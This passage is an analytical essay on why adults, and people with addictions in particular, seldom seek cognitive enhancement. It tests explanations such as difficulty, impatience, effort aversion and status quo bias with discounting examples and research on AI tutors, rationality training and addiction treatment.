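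In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. One group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group could also use an ordinary chatbot, and a third could use a version that gave hints written by teachers and avoided giving away the answer. All the students then took an exam without help.

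| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better than textbooks alone | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They didn't realise that they had learned less.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code.

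But AI can also teach well. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor and typically took less time. Their teachers had designed it to take them through each problem one step at a time. The students were tested straight after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered later. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations from a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, in which pupils worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional teaching rather than the chatbot.

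People can learn from a tool that nobody designed for teaching. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer support staff as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff with access resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and novices gained the most. When the system broke down, staff who had used it for a while still worked faster than before they got it. Perhaps they learned because they had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it. The study was not randomised, but the gradual introduction makes the comparison fairly convincing.

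These results suggest that whether someone's own ability grows depends mostly on whether they still do the thinking. The AI systems in the trials were much weaker than those of late 2026. People probably perform much better with the newer systems, but a student who copies answers from a better chatbot gets no more practice.

Losing the ability to do a task unaided matters little to someone who will always have a good AI system, but it matters more to someone who has to sit exams or judge whether the system's answer is right.

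### Gains and costs compared

The figures below are rough and come from different tests and groups of people. "Carries over" means people also improved at things they hadn't practised or that the method didn't directly cover.

| Method | Typical gain | How long it lasts | Carries over? | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra year of compulsory school | About 2 IQ points | Into old age | To many tests, perhaps not to general ability | A year, mostly at public expense |
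| Extra year of higher education | 0.4 to 1.2 IQ points | Decades, though it may shrink | Unclear | A year's pay, plus fees |
| Brain training | Large on the trained tasks, 0 to 0.12 standard deviations beyond working memory | Unclear | Barely | 5 to 10 hours, low risk |
| Speed training in old age | 29–48% less dementia | Ten years | Apparently, to driving and falls | About 12 hours, plus boosters |
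| Methylphenidate | 0.21 standard deviations | Hours | Not to the knapsack puzzles | Poor sleep, faster heart rate, dependence |
| Modafinil | 0.12 standard deviations | Hours | Not to the knapsack puzzles | Side effects, including poor sleep |
| Game or video about biases | 19–46% less bias | At least two to three months | Yes, to untaught problems and a business case | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Forecasting course | 6–11% better accuracy | Most of a year | To new questions about world events | Under an hour |
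| Rationality workshop | Self-reported improvements, with no comparison group | About a year | Unclear | Several days and several thousand dollars |
| AI that supplies answers | 48% better practice scores | Only while in use | No, and exam scores fell by 17% | Little money, some loss of skill |
| AI that tutors | From no gain to about twice the learning of a good class | Untested beyond the short term | Sometimes, to work without the AI | Little money, some design work by teachers |

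## Telling difficulty apart from other reasons for not trying

Most methods that help adults think better give small gains and take time that adults could spend on something else, so an adult who doesn't try to become smarter may be acting sensibly. As before, an attempt is worth making only if *p* × *B* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit, with later gains given less weight, and *C* is the cost, including the opportunity cost.

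### A worked example

Suppose a course takes 300 hours that someone could otherwise spend earning $20 an hour, so it costs them $6,000. It has a one in five chance of raising their earnings by $2,000 a year for 20 years.

The extra pay comes to $40,000 before discounting. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the first $2,000 counts as about $1,900 and the last as about $750. Over all 20 years:

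*B* = 2,000/1.05 + 2,000/1.05² + … + 2,000/1.05²⁰ ≈ $24,900

With a one in five chance of success, the expected benefit is about $4,985. This is less than the $6,000 cost, so the person should turn the course down. If it took only 200 hours, it would cost $4,000 and they should take it.

The most time that anyone should spend on this course depends heavily on how much they discount the future:

| Discount rate | Value of the extra pay | Value after allowing for failure | Most hours worth spending |
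|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40,000 | $8,000 | 400 |
| 5% | $24,900 | $4,985 | 249 |
| 20% | $9,700 | $1,950 | 97 |
| 40% | $5,000 | $1,000 | 50 |

At 40 percent, the extra pay is worth less than the $6,000 cost, so the person shouldn't spend 300 hours on the course even if it were certain to work.

### What it means for difficulty to be the reason

When we say that difficulty, rather than low value, keeps an agent from seeking enhancement, we mean that the agent would seek it if it were easy. The person with the 5 percent discount rate fits this description, because they would sign up if the course were 51 hours shorter.

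An agent will accept almost any improvement that takes no time, effort or money, so their willingness to accept it on those terms doesn't show that difficulty is what stops them. Suppose someone close to retirement has a one in five chance of gaining $100 in total from the course. That chance is worth $20, so they would spend an hour on the course at most. They would take it if it required nothing of them, but it would be misleading to blame difficulty when they have so little to gain. It is more informative to ask how much less demanding the improvement would have to be before the agent started.

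The person with the 40 percent discount rate is harder to classify. They would start if the course took less than 50 hours, so it could be called too difficult for them, but they would also start if the reward came sooner. Suppose an employer shortens the course to 200 hours and offers those who pass either the usual $2,000 a year or a single immediate payment of $24,900. A person who discounts at 5 percent values the two rewards equally and will take the course for either, but a person who discounts at 40 percent will take it only for the single payment. An observer who saw the second person refuse the annual payments might wrongly conclude that they found 200 hours of study too hard.

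Even this test can mislead, because someone who can't pay next month's rent will also want the money immediately, however patient they are by nature. The observer could check for this by offering a loan.

### What each explanation predicts

The same approach applies to the other reasons an agent might not try. We expect the agent to respond differently to a change in the enhancement depending on which reason it has.

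| Why the agent doesn't try | If the cost falls | If the reward comes sooner | If someone points out the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement is too difficult | Starts after a moderate fall | Starts if it was a close call | No change |
| It is worth little to the agent | Starts only when it is almost free | No change | No change |
| The agent is impatient | Starts only after a large fall | Starts | No change |
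| The agent hasn't noticed the benefit | No change | Little change | Starts |
| The agent dislikes mental effort | Starts if the work becomes less taxing | Starts if it was a close call | No change |
| The agent prefers whatever it already has | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The agent doesn't want to become different | Refuses even if it is free | No change | No change, unless the description makes it seem less of a threat |

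These predictions assume that only one thing is stopping the agent. Someone who has never heard of a 300-hour course, and would find it too long anyway, won't respond to an advertisement for it or to a shorter version that nobody tells them about. They will respond only if the course is shortened and they are told about it. So it makes sense to tell the agent about the benefit first, then vary the time or effort required.

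### Whether enhancement loses out to other uses of time

In 2014 Katja Grace, who was running an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggested that adults put little effort into raising their intelligence because they usually have better things to do. Grace was playing devil's advocate because she had found no strong criticism of Bostrom's thesis, and she gave no data. But the suggestion is plausible, and it fits Gallow's point that whether something is worth pursuing depends on the alternatives as well as its benefits.

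Grace was talking about adults, so mass schooling is not a counterexample, even though most societies put children through ten or more years of it. The rule gives a different answer for children. Suppose the 300-hour course would give a ten-year-old an extra $2,000 a year for 40 years, starting in ten years, and that the child's time is worth $5 an hour. At 5 percent discounting, a one in five chance of this is worth about $4,200, and the course costs $1,500. A 60-year-old with five years left at work would gain about $1,700 and give up $6,000. People do most of their learning when young, as they would if they weighed costs and benefits this way.

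Schooling is still weak evidence for Grace's explanation. Children go because parents and the law make them, and parents also want schools to provide qualifications, friends and somewhere safe to spend the day. A better test would be whether adults study more when their time becomes less valuable, for example after they lose a job, and whether they choose courses that improve their thinking or only give them a certificate.

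Caffeine is a more direct test because adults choose it freely. It takes no study, costs little and makes people more alert within the hour, and many people use it every day. We would expect this if adults valued clearer thinking but found most ways of getting it too difficult.

But caffeine differs from a 300-hour course in other ways. It works quickly, which suits impatient people. People already know about its benefit, so they don't need to discover it. It wears off by the evening, so it doesn't threaten their sense of who they are. Many people also drink coffee for the taste, or because they get a headache without it. Caffeine's popularity is therefore some evidence that people value alertness, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations for not pursuing enhancement is right.

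### People who never look for a better way

Grace's explanation depends on adults having compared enhancement with the alternatives, at least roughly. Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, argues that people often don't do this. Salamon likens them to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. The child fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, so the failure needs no special explanation. Most ways of pursuing a goal are likewise ineffective, and people tend to act from habit or pick something that feels connected with the goal, as when an aspiring comedian watches re-runs of a *Garfield* cartoon to improve.

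Salamon lists steps that would help with almost any goal but that people don't take automatically, such as asking what they are trying to achieve, finding out how others have achieved it, testing several methods and putting most of their effort into whichever works best. Salamon also points out that many people who type for hours a day still use two fingers and have never tried a typing course.

In the typing example, the time and effort of practice are unlikely to explain why people don't try. Suppose someone types for two hours a day at 30 words a minute, and 40 hours of practice would raise their speed to 45. They would then finish the same work 40 minutes sooner each day and recover the practice time in 60 working days. Even a very impatient person should accept that. If they haven't practiced, it is probably because they never asked whether they could type faster.

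Nobody has time to investigate every possible improvement, but that doesn't excuse neglecting the largest decisions. Salamon notes that many people spend years training for a job "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. At $20 an hour, five hours of checking would cost $100, far less than training for the wrong career.

If Salamon is right, pointing out the benefit should help, but it may not be enough. Someone may agree that a course would be good for them and still not enrol, just as a person can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be afraid to walk on it. So if the information has no effect, an observer should not conclude that the person has weighed up the course and rejected it. The observer could check by making it easier to act, for instance by arranging for the person to attend with a friend. If that works, the course was probably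 worth it to them all along.

Salamon's evidence consists of familiar examples rather than measurements, so it doesn't tell us how often people overlook worthwhile enhancements.

### Doubts about the payoff

Adults might also neglect rationality training because it would do little for them. *Extreme Rationality* (Alexander, 2009) argues this about formal study that goes beyond the reasoning skills of an intelligent, scientifically literate person. When somebody asked the readers of a rationality forum how such study had improved their lives, only a handful replied, and most of the benefits they named weren't very practical. Alexander would have expected readers to overreport benefits, because people like to think that anything they've spent a long time on has helped them.

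Alexander guesses that the correlation between this kind of rationality and practical success is about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in fields such as finance. Even a correlation of 0.1 could matter. If a one-standard-deviation increase in income means earning twice as much, as in the earlier example about IQ, someone one standard deviation more rational would typically earn about 7 percent more. For a full-time worker on $20 an hour, that is roughly $2,900 a year, which is more than the course in the worked example would pay. However, this estimate relies on a guess, the correlation may not be causal, and gaining a standard deviation could take far more than 300 hours.

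Alexander also suggests why better reasoning might not lead to success. Most people already reason well enough about practical matters such as business, and many skills don't depend on explicit reasoning, just as nobody becomes good at pool by studying calculus. Alexander considers lack of willpower the most important reason. Alexander tried recording conscious decisions and found that there were few, that formal techniques rarely affected them, and that Alexander often didn't act on the conclusions. Alexander wrote the essay, for example, after concluding that the time would be better spent studying.

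In the worked example, suppose the course pays $2,000 a year by improving the person's decisions, but they carry out only a quarter of those decisions. The benefit falls to $500 a year, and the course is worth about 60 hours instead of 249. This person values their goals as much as anyone else does, but they would gain more from learning to follow through on decisions than from learning to make better ones.

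One reader of the essay replied that some improvements need very little willpower. People could check a job's pay and their odds of getting it before training for it, or explain how a request would benefit the other person. The forecasting course from the previous section, which takes less than an hour, is another example, although its trials didn't test whether it made anyone more successful.

### The unpleasantness of thinking

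Enhancement often requires mental effort, and people may avoid it because they dislike the effort itself. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, tested whether people prefer easier thinking when nothing else is at stake. On each of 500 turns, 43 people chose a card from one of two decks. The card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour usually stayed the same in one deck and usually changed in the other, so people using the second deck had to keep switching between tasks.

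People chose the easier deck 68 percent of the time. They believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so they weren't trying to finish early. The 14 people who made more mistakes with the easier deck still chose it 80 percent of the time, so they weren't just avoiding mistakes. The 12 people who said they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks chose the easier one 71 percent of the time.

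Other experiments have found the same tendency. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 people chose the easier option 65 percent of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, 92 percent of participants chose the easier one more often. But in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, where the experiments took each person's skill into account, people were largely indifferent between two fairly close levels of difficulty, and some preferred the harder one.

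Intelligent people find most thinking easier, but the evidence is mixed on whether they mind mental effort less. In a smaller experiment by Kool and colleagues, the people who lost the most time when switching tasks were also the keenest to avoid switching. But in the sample of about 800, people with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more than others. Perhaps they were quicker to work out which option was easier.

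In most of these experiments the reward was the same whichever option people chose, so the results show that people would rather avoid effort, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. A mild dislike would matter only when the choice was close. For example, the 200-hour version of the course costs $4,000 and is worth $4,985. If the person would want another $5 an hour to put up with studying, the cost rises to $5,000 and the course is no longer worth taking.

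Dislike of effort is one kind of difficulty in this sense, because it adds to *C*. It differs from other kinds in what would reduce it. Paying the person's fees wouldn't make the studying more pleasant, but a better teacher might.

People also put in more effort when they have more to gain. Kool and Botvinick (2014) treat mental effort as a choice between labour and leisure, like deciding how many hours to work. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people choosing a film made little effort when all the films were appealing, and more when good ones were scarce. So if someone makes no effort to improve their thinking, we can't call it laziness without also asking what they expect to gain.

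People's choices don't directly show how thinking feels to them. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies in which 4,670 people rated how much effort a task took and how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt. Tasks that took more effort tended to feel worse. This was true for people with and without a university education and for both varied and repetitive tasks, although the link was somewhat weaker in studies from Asia. David and colleagues think people who enjoy chess do so despite the mental effort, because they like winning and getting better.

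In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) dispute this conclusion. They argue that the question about effort measured how difficult a task was rather than how intensely people were thinking. They also say it is unclear whether people had chosen any of the tasks for themselves. Theories of motivation predict that self-chosen tasks will feel better the more effort people put into them. Another problem, which David and colleagues acknowledge, is that participants usually got the same pay however hard the task was. Participants may have resented being underpaid rather than having to think.

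These objections matter here because people who try to improve their own thinking usually do so by choice and expect to benefit. The studies are more informative about a worker whose employer sends them on a course than about someone who signs up for one out of curiosity.

### Preferring things as they are

People might also turn down enhancement because it would be a change. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey that asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with a reliable supply, 60 percent preferred to keep it, and 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable supply that the other customers had. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58 percent preferred to keep it, and 6 percent chose the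 reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias also affects opinions about raising human intelligence. Their reversal test is to ask people who think an increase would be bad whether a decrease would be good. Most would say no, and they then have to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for their opinion.

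One possible explanation is that the change itself would be disruptive, even if the result were better. Bostrom and Ord answer this with a second thought experiment. A chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will gradually become more intelligent than they were originally. It would be absurd to poison the water again to stop this. Yet the result is the same as if healthy people had taken the therapy, and society would have to adjust to it in the same way.

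This argument is about whether enhancement would be good for society, but a similar test works for an individual. Suppose an illness lowers someone's IQ by five points, and a 300-hour course would restore them. If the person would take this course to recover, but wouldn't take an equally long one to gain five points above their normal level, the time and effort can't explain the difference. The benefit probably can't explain all of it either, because the large studies by Brown, Wai and Chabris found that the returns to ability stay roughly constant.

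People can still have good reasons to care more about a loss than a gain. Losing five points might leave an accountant unable to do the job, while gaining five might change little. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked one way of answering it. The test is best used to find out whether someone has a reason for staying as they are, rather than to prove that they don't.

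### Not wanting to become someone else

Some people may turn down an enhancement because it would change something they consider part of themselves. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as being comfortable in company, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate.

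Reluctance to change fundamental traits is unlikely to explain why people don't improve their memory or reasoning. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) ranks traits by how fundamental people considered them, with rote memory, wakefulness and mathematical ability near the bottom and self-confidence, empathy and kindness at the top. According to Overcoming Bias' *Improved Cores Unwanted*, more people wanted to improve their memory, mathematical ability and wakefulness than their empathy or self-control.

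The low demand for self-control matters more for our question, because someone who doesn't carry out their decisions has less to gain from making better ones. But the studies asked about drugs, and a person who refuses a pill for self-control might still want to develop more of it through practice, or might think they already have enough.

When an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be themselves, rather than as enhancing them, they also became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. Their reluctance therefore came at least partly from what they thought the drug would do to them, rather than from how hard it was to get, and a lower price would not have addressed that worry.

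Overcoming Bias suggests that people may be least willing to examine the beliefs that matter most to their identity. If so, someone might welcome a better memory but avoid a course in critical thinking, just as a devout person might avoid philosophy. Unlike status quo bias, this avoidance needn't be a mistake if the person's final goals depend on those beliefs.

### What people say they would accept

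The simplest way to find out whether difficulty stops people would be to ask whether they would use an enhancement that was safe and easy, but many surveys ask other questions. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, American adults who thought brain enhancements would do society more harm than good outnumbered those who thought the opposite. Among those who expressed an opinion, more called such enhancements morally unacceptable than acceptable. Respondents were a little more positive about gene editing to reduce disease, which 36 percent expected to do more good than harm and 28 percent expected to do the opposite.

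These figures do not reliably predict how many people would use a brain enhancement. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral views of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they were willing to take it. Someone could worry about what enhancement would do to society and still use it to keep up with their colleagues.

A more useful survey would describe one specific gain, such as remembering names more reliably, and ask the same people whether they would accept it if it took different amounts of practice. It might offer the gain for no practice, then for ten hours, then for 300. People who accept ten hours but refuse 300 probably find it too difficult. People who refuse even when it is free, safe and effortless must have some other reason, and the survey could ask whether they have no use for it or don't want to change. It should also ask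 whether people had ever thought about improving their memory, because some who accept the ten hours may never have looked for a way to do it.

People might still exaggerate what they would do, since promising ten hours of practice is easier than completing them. Researchers could check by offering real courses of different lengths to randomly chosen groups and counting how many people in each group finish.

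## Whether difficulty explains why people with addictions do not seek enhancement

To distinguish difficulty from other explanations, researchers would have to observe what people do when enhancement becomes easier or pays off sooner. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggested in 2021 that addicts neglect enhancement because it is hard to achieve, but they had no observations of this kind. Mir-Montazeri, who had worked as a doctor on a psychiatric ward, describes a patient called Dave, who is a composite of several real people. Dave started taking heroin and other drugs at about 14. His family repeatedly let him sleep on their couch, and each time he left within days, taking their money and anything else he could carry.

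They argue that long use of a drug weakens the brain's response to other rewards, so an addict loses interest in food, sex and old friends. A drug that the person first took as a means, perhaps to relieve pain or perform better, becomes a final goal. They liken the result to a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips. They don't say that addicts choose well, only that addicts try to get as much of the drug as they can. Of Bostrom's five convergent goals, they find three in addicts: resources, better technology and (a stretch, they admit) goal preservation. Spelled out, the argument about enhancement is:

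1. An addict wants drugs and little else.
2. Thinking better would help an addict get drugs.
3. Addicts pursue other things that help them get drugs, such as money.
4. They don't pursue cognitive enhancement.
5. So enhancement is presumably harder to achieve than those other things.

The last step follows only if nothing else could explain the fourth step, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner do not test it. In a footnote, they give a master's degree in organic chemistry as their example of an enhancement that people with addictions don't seek.

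Suppose someone spends $50 a day on drugs, and a chemistry degree would let them make their own for free for 20 years after graduating. A first degree and a master's take six years of study, and the person's time is worth $24,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the savings are worth about $170,000 today and the study time about $122,000, so an even chance of failing would be enough to deter a rational person. At 40 percent, the savings are worth about $6,000 and the study time $52,000, so the wait alone would deter them, even if they were sure to graduate. The degree is also one of the most demanding enhancements anyone could pick. Difficulty is a much less plausible explanation if people with addictions also ignore an hour's course on probability.

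Staying alive is also missing from the three goals. Someone who uses a drug daily and dies after 10 years gets 3,650 doses, while someone who uses it every other day for 30 years gets 5,475. A patient person who wanted as many doses as possible would choose the longer life, but at an annual discount rate of 40 percent, the 10 years of daily use are worth nearly twice as much. Craving could also make moderation difficult, so difficulty remains a possible explanation, but impatience would account for both missing goals.

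### Whether people with addictions want only drugs

Economists have also modelled the person with an addiction as a maximiser, but one with wider interests. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, suppose that a person's utility at any moment depends on three things:

*u*(*y*, *c*, *S*)

Here *c* is how much of the drug the person uses, *y* is everything else they consume, and *S* is the stock built up by past use. In the simplest version, *S* changes at the rate *c* − *δS*, where *δ* is how quickly the effects of past use fade. If the drug is harmful, a larger *S* makes the person worse off and can reduce their earnings, but it can also make the next dose more attractive.

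If past use makes present use attractive enough, there is a threshold above which use grows and below which it falls to zero. Suppose the threshold is ten doses a month and the distance from it doubles every month. Someone who takes 12 doses this month will take 14 next month, then 18, then 26. Someone who takes 9 will take 8, then 6, then 2, then none. Becker and Murphy use thresholds to explain how a few stressful months can leave a person with a lasting addiction, and why people tend to end strong addictions abruptly.

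The person in this model also looks ahead. The full price of a dose is what the person pays plus the value they now place on the harm it will do later. Suppose a day's use costs $20 and will do $60 of damage to health and earnings in five years. The full price is $67 at a discount rate of 5 percent and $31 at 40 percent. Becker and Murphy call even a person with the higher rate rational, because by "rational" they mean following a consistent plan, however little weight it gives to the future. The higher rate would also make the later rewards of study look small. In this model, impatience can therefore lead someone towards drugs and away from enhancement even if enhancement is not especially difficult.

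The evidence that people with addictions plan ahead in this way is mixed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier support for the model was fragile, but that smoking falls when a state announces a future rise in cigarette tax. Smokers evidently think about the future, though people who expect to lack self-control might also respond to the announcement. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

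Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, thinks addiction is voluntary but not rational. Suppose a day of drug use is always worth 2 more than a day without it, but regular use makes every day worse. For someone who never uses the drug, an ordinary day is worth 8 and a day of use would be worth 10. For someone who uses it daily, these values fall to 2 and 4. A person who compares only today's options will use the drug every day and get 4 a day instead of 8. In a laboratory task where people could consider either just the immediate options or also their later effects, current and former heavy drug users were more likely than others to consider just the immediate options.

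Heyman also notes that most people with addictions eventually quit. He takes this to suggest that the drawbacks of their drug use outweighed the benefits, and so that addiction is irrational. Becker and Murphy would reply that someone can have good reasons to start and, after losing a job or finding a less painful way to quit, good reasons to stop. So quitting alone doesn't show whether the earlier drug use was a mistake.

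But the way people quit is evidence against single-mindedness. Heyman draws on an American survey in which half of the people who had ever been dependent on cocaine had stopped using it heavily within four years. Reaching half took six years for marijuana and 16 for alcohol. The chance of stopping stayed about the same from year to year, at roughly 16 percent for cocaine, 11 percent for marijuana and 4 percent for alcohol. Only 16 percent of those who were still dependent were in treatment, even counting self-help groups. People who had quit often said they wanted to be better parents, to make their own parents proud or to stop embarrassing their families.

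Some of this recovery may not be real. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* points out that the diagnosis is unreliable, so the same person may meet the criteria in one interview and not in another. But according to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, only 5 percent of the American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam were still addicted in their first year home. Unreliable interviews can hardly explain a drop that large.

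Payments can change drug use much faster. In contingency management, clinics give patients money, vouchers or prizes for passing drug tests or attending treatment. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 74 trials with 10,444 adults, all taking a medicine such as methadone. The maximum payment available to patients averaged about $10 to $15 a day. Payment raised abstinence by 0.58 standard deviations, which puts about 72 percent of the paid patients ahead of the average unpaid one. The effect was larger when patients could earn more.

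This shows that people with addictions respond to incentives, but so might a determined drug maximiser, who could stay off drugs for three months, collect $1,000 and then spend it all on drugs. Bolívar and colleagues found no remaining benefit in the seven trials that followed patients after the payments stopped, as we would expect if patients were doing this. But *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites another meta-analysis in which people who had received contingency management were more likely than other patients to be abstinent a year later. And University of Michigan's *Fewer deaths seen among veterans in incentive-based drug recovery* describes a study of American veterans with stimulant addictions, in which those who received contingency management had a 41 percent lower risk of dying. NEJM Clinician reports that the study compared 1,481 patients with the same number of similar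 veterans. The study wasn't randomised, so the treated veterans may have been more determined to recover, but a lower death rate seems unlikely if they were just saving the money for drugs.

Some evidence does fit the maximiser. In *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction*, Pickard (2017) notes that some people go through withdrawal on purpose to lower their tolerance, so that the drug will cost them less when they start again. At least some people with addictions can therefore put up with something unpleasant for a later benefit. This makes it harder to explain why they neglect every enhancement by saying that they are generally unable to plan or tolerate discomfort.

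Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, argue that addiction is neither compulsion nor ordinary choice. For the question about enhancement, we need only the weaker conclusion that most people with addictions want other things as well as the drug. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe a therapy that depends on these other desires. Therapists give patients cards with values such as love, honesty and success, ask them to pick the ones that matter most, and then discuss how drug use conflicts with those values.

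Having several goals usually makes enhancement more valuable. Dave could use better judgement to keep a job or repair his relationship with his parents, as well as to find heroin. These other goals don't make his failure to seek enhancement any easier to explain, but they make it look more like the way adults without addictions ordinarily neglect enhancement.

### Whether they really seek no enhancement

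The claim that people with addictions don't seek enhancement also depends on what counts as enhancement. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner themselves say that people may first take a drug to improve their performance. Someone who takes amphetamine to stay alert through night shifts is using a cognitive enhancer by the broad definition. If they become dependent, they may keep taking it partly to stay alert, and an observer who attributes all of their use to addiction will miss this. The observer could check by offering them a medicine that kept them equally alert without the high. A person who took the medicine on working days and amphetamine at weekends would be pursuing both alertness and the high.

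Someone who takes stimulants to think better might still not think any better. In the knapsack experiment, stimulants made healthy people work harder without solving more of the puzzles. But the argument is about whether people seek enhancement, and someone can seek it by a method that doesn't work.

For many people with addictions, the most effective enhancement may be quitting the drug. *Neurocognitive outcomes in adolescents with and without four weeks of cannabis abstinence* (Schuster, Costello and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies that found improvements in adults' brains and thinking after they gave up drugs, including on tests of flexible thinking and decision-making. By Heyman's figures, most people who become addicted to an illegal drug have stopped by about age 30. Many therefore get this enhancement eventually, usually by quitting for the sake of family, money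 or staying out of court.

Someone who wanted only drugs couldn't benefit from enhancement that required giving them up, unless they stopped only for a while, as people do to lower their tolerance. Their other options, such as courses and memory exercises, give most adults small gains. So even if the argument were right about what people with addictions want, enhancement might be worth less to them than to other people, because the best method would require them to stop taking the drugs they wanted it for.

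### Impatience, lack of time and impaired thinking

Psychologists usually measure delay discounting by asking people to choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. A common formula for the answers is:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

*V* is what a reward of size *A* is worth now if it comes after *D* days, and a larger *k* means more impatience. The formula describes hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses most of its value early in the wait and the rest more slowly. Heyman cites an experiment by Kirby and colleagues as evidence that discounting distinguishes people with addictions from other drug users.

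Suppose someone values $50 today and $100 in 30 days equally, which makes *k* 1/30. For this person, $100 in a year is worth about $7.60 today. Suppose also that ten hours of training would save them $5 a day for a year, perhaps because they would forget fewer appointments and pay fewer fines. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the training costs them $200. If the savings start tomorrow, they are worth about $384, so even this very impatient person should train. If the savings start after six months, they are worth only about $151, and the person should refuse.

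Steep discounting can explain why someone ignores training that helps only slowly, but not why they ignore training that would help within days. It also fits what Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner say addicts are good at. Persuading a relative to lend them money or a couch takes some planning, but the benefit comes the same evening.

If impatience is the obstacle, the people it affects most may also have the most to gain from treatment. Virginia Tech's *Addicts who live in the moment may benefit most* (2014) describes an analysis of five studies with 222 people addicted to stimulants, heroin or tobacco. Those who discounted the future most steeply at the start became much more patient during treatment and cut their drug use the most, while the others' patience changed little. Part of the gain in patience could be chance, because people with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to average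 on the next. The steepest discounters may also have been the heaviest users, with the most room to cut down. But one of the treatments that worked was memory training, so some people may be too impatient to seek an enhancement that would make them more patient.

Lack of time is a different obstacle. Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, describes daily routines that revolve around getting and using drugs. An hour can then be worth far more than the wage it earns. Suppose someone earns $10 an hour and needs six hours' pay by evening to avoid withdrawal. If they spend one of those hours on training, they lose $10 and also spend the night in withdrawal, which they might have paid $50 to avoid. Ten such hours would cost them the equivalent of $600, including $100 in lost wages.

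This opportunity cost is part of *C*, so a person who doesn't seek enhancement because of it does find enhancement too difficult. Patients who start methadone treatment no longer have to find money for heroin every day. If lack of time had been stopping them, they should show more interest in courses and training soon afterwards, even if they are as impatient as before. This would be limited evidence, though, because a patient who has chosen methadone may also have started to want different things.

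Drug use can also impair thinking, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner say that people's abilities decline as their addiction progresses. Impairment makes a course harder to follow and may stop people from noticing that they need one. But it also leaves them more to regain. *Computerized Working-Memory Training as a Candidate Adjunctive Treatment for Addiction* suggests that memory training may help only people who start with a marked deficit. If so, *p* would be higher for someone whose memory has been damaged by drugs than for a healthy adult.

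Some groups of regular drug users do worse than non-users on only some cognitive tests. The teenage cannabis users whom Schuster and colleagues tested recalled fewer words from a list than non-users did, but made fewer errors on a test of spatial memory. The users were about a year older, which may have helped them.

### When thinking more clearly would mean quitting

Two of Bostrom's convergent goals, cognitive enhancement and goal preservation, can conflict in addiction. If enhancement would lead an addict to quit, an addict who wants to preserve the goal of using drugs has a reason to avoid enhancement, even if it is easy. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner list goal preservation among the things addicts do pursue, so their account allows an explanation other than difficulty for why addicts do not seek enhancement.

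Some evidence links better thinking to quitting. Heyman reports that people with more years of schooling are more likely to give up drugs. They also tend to have higher incomes and more to lose, so the schooling itself may not be the reason.

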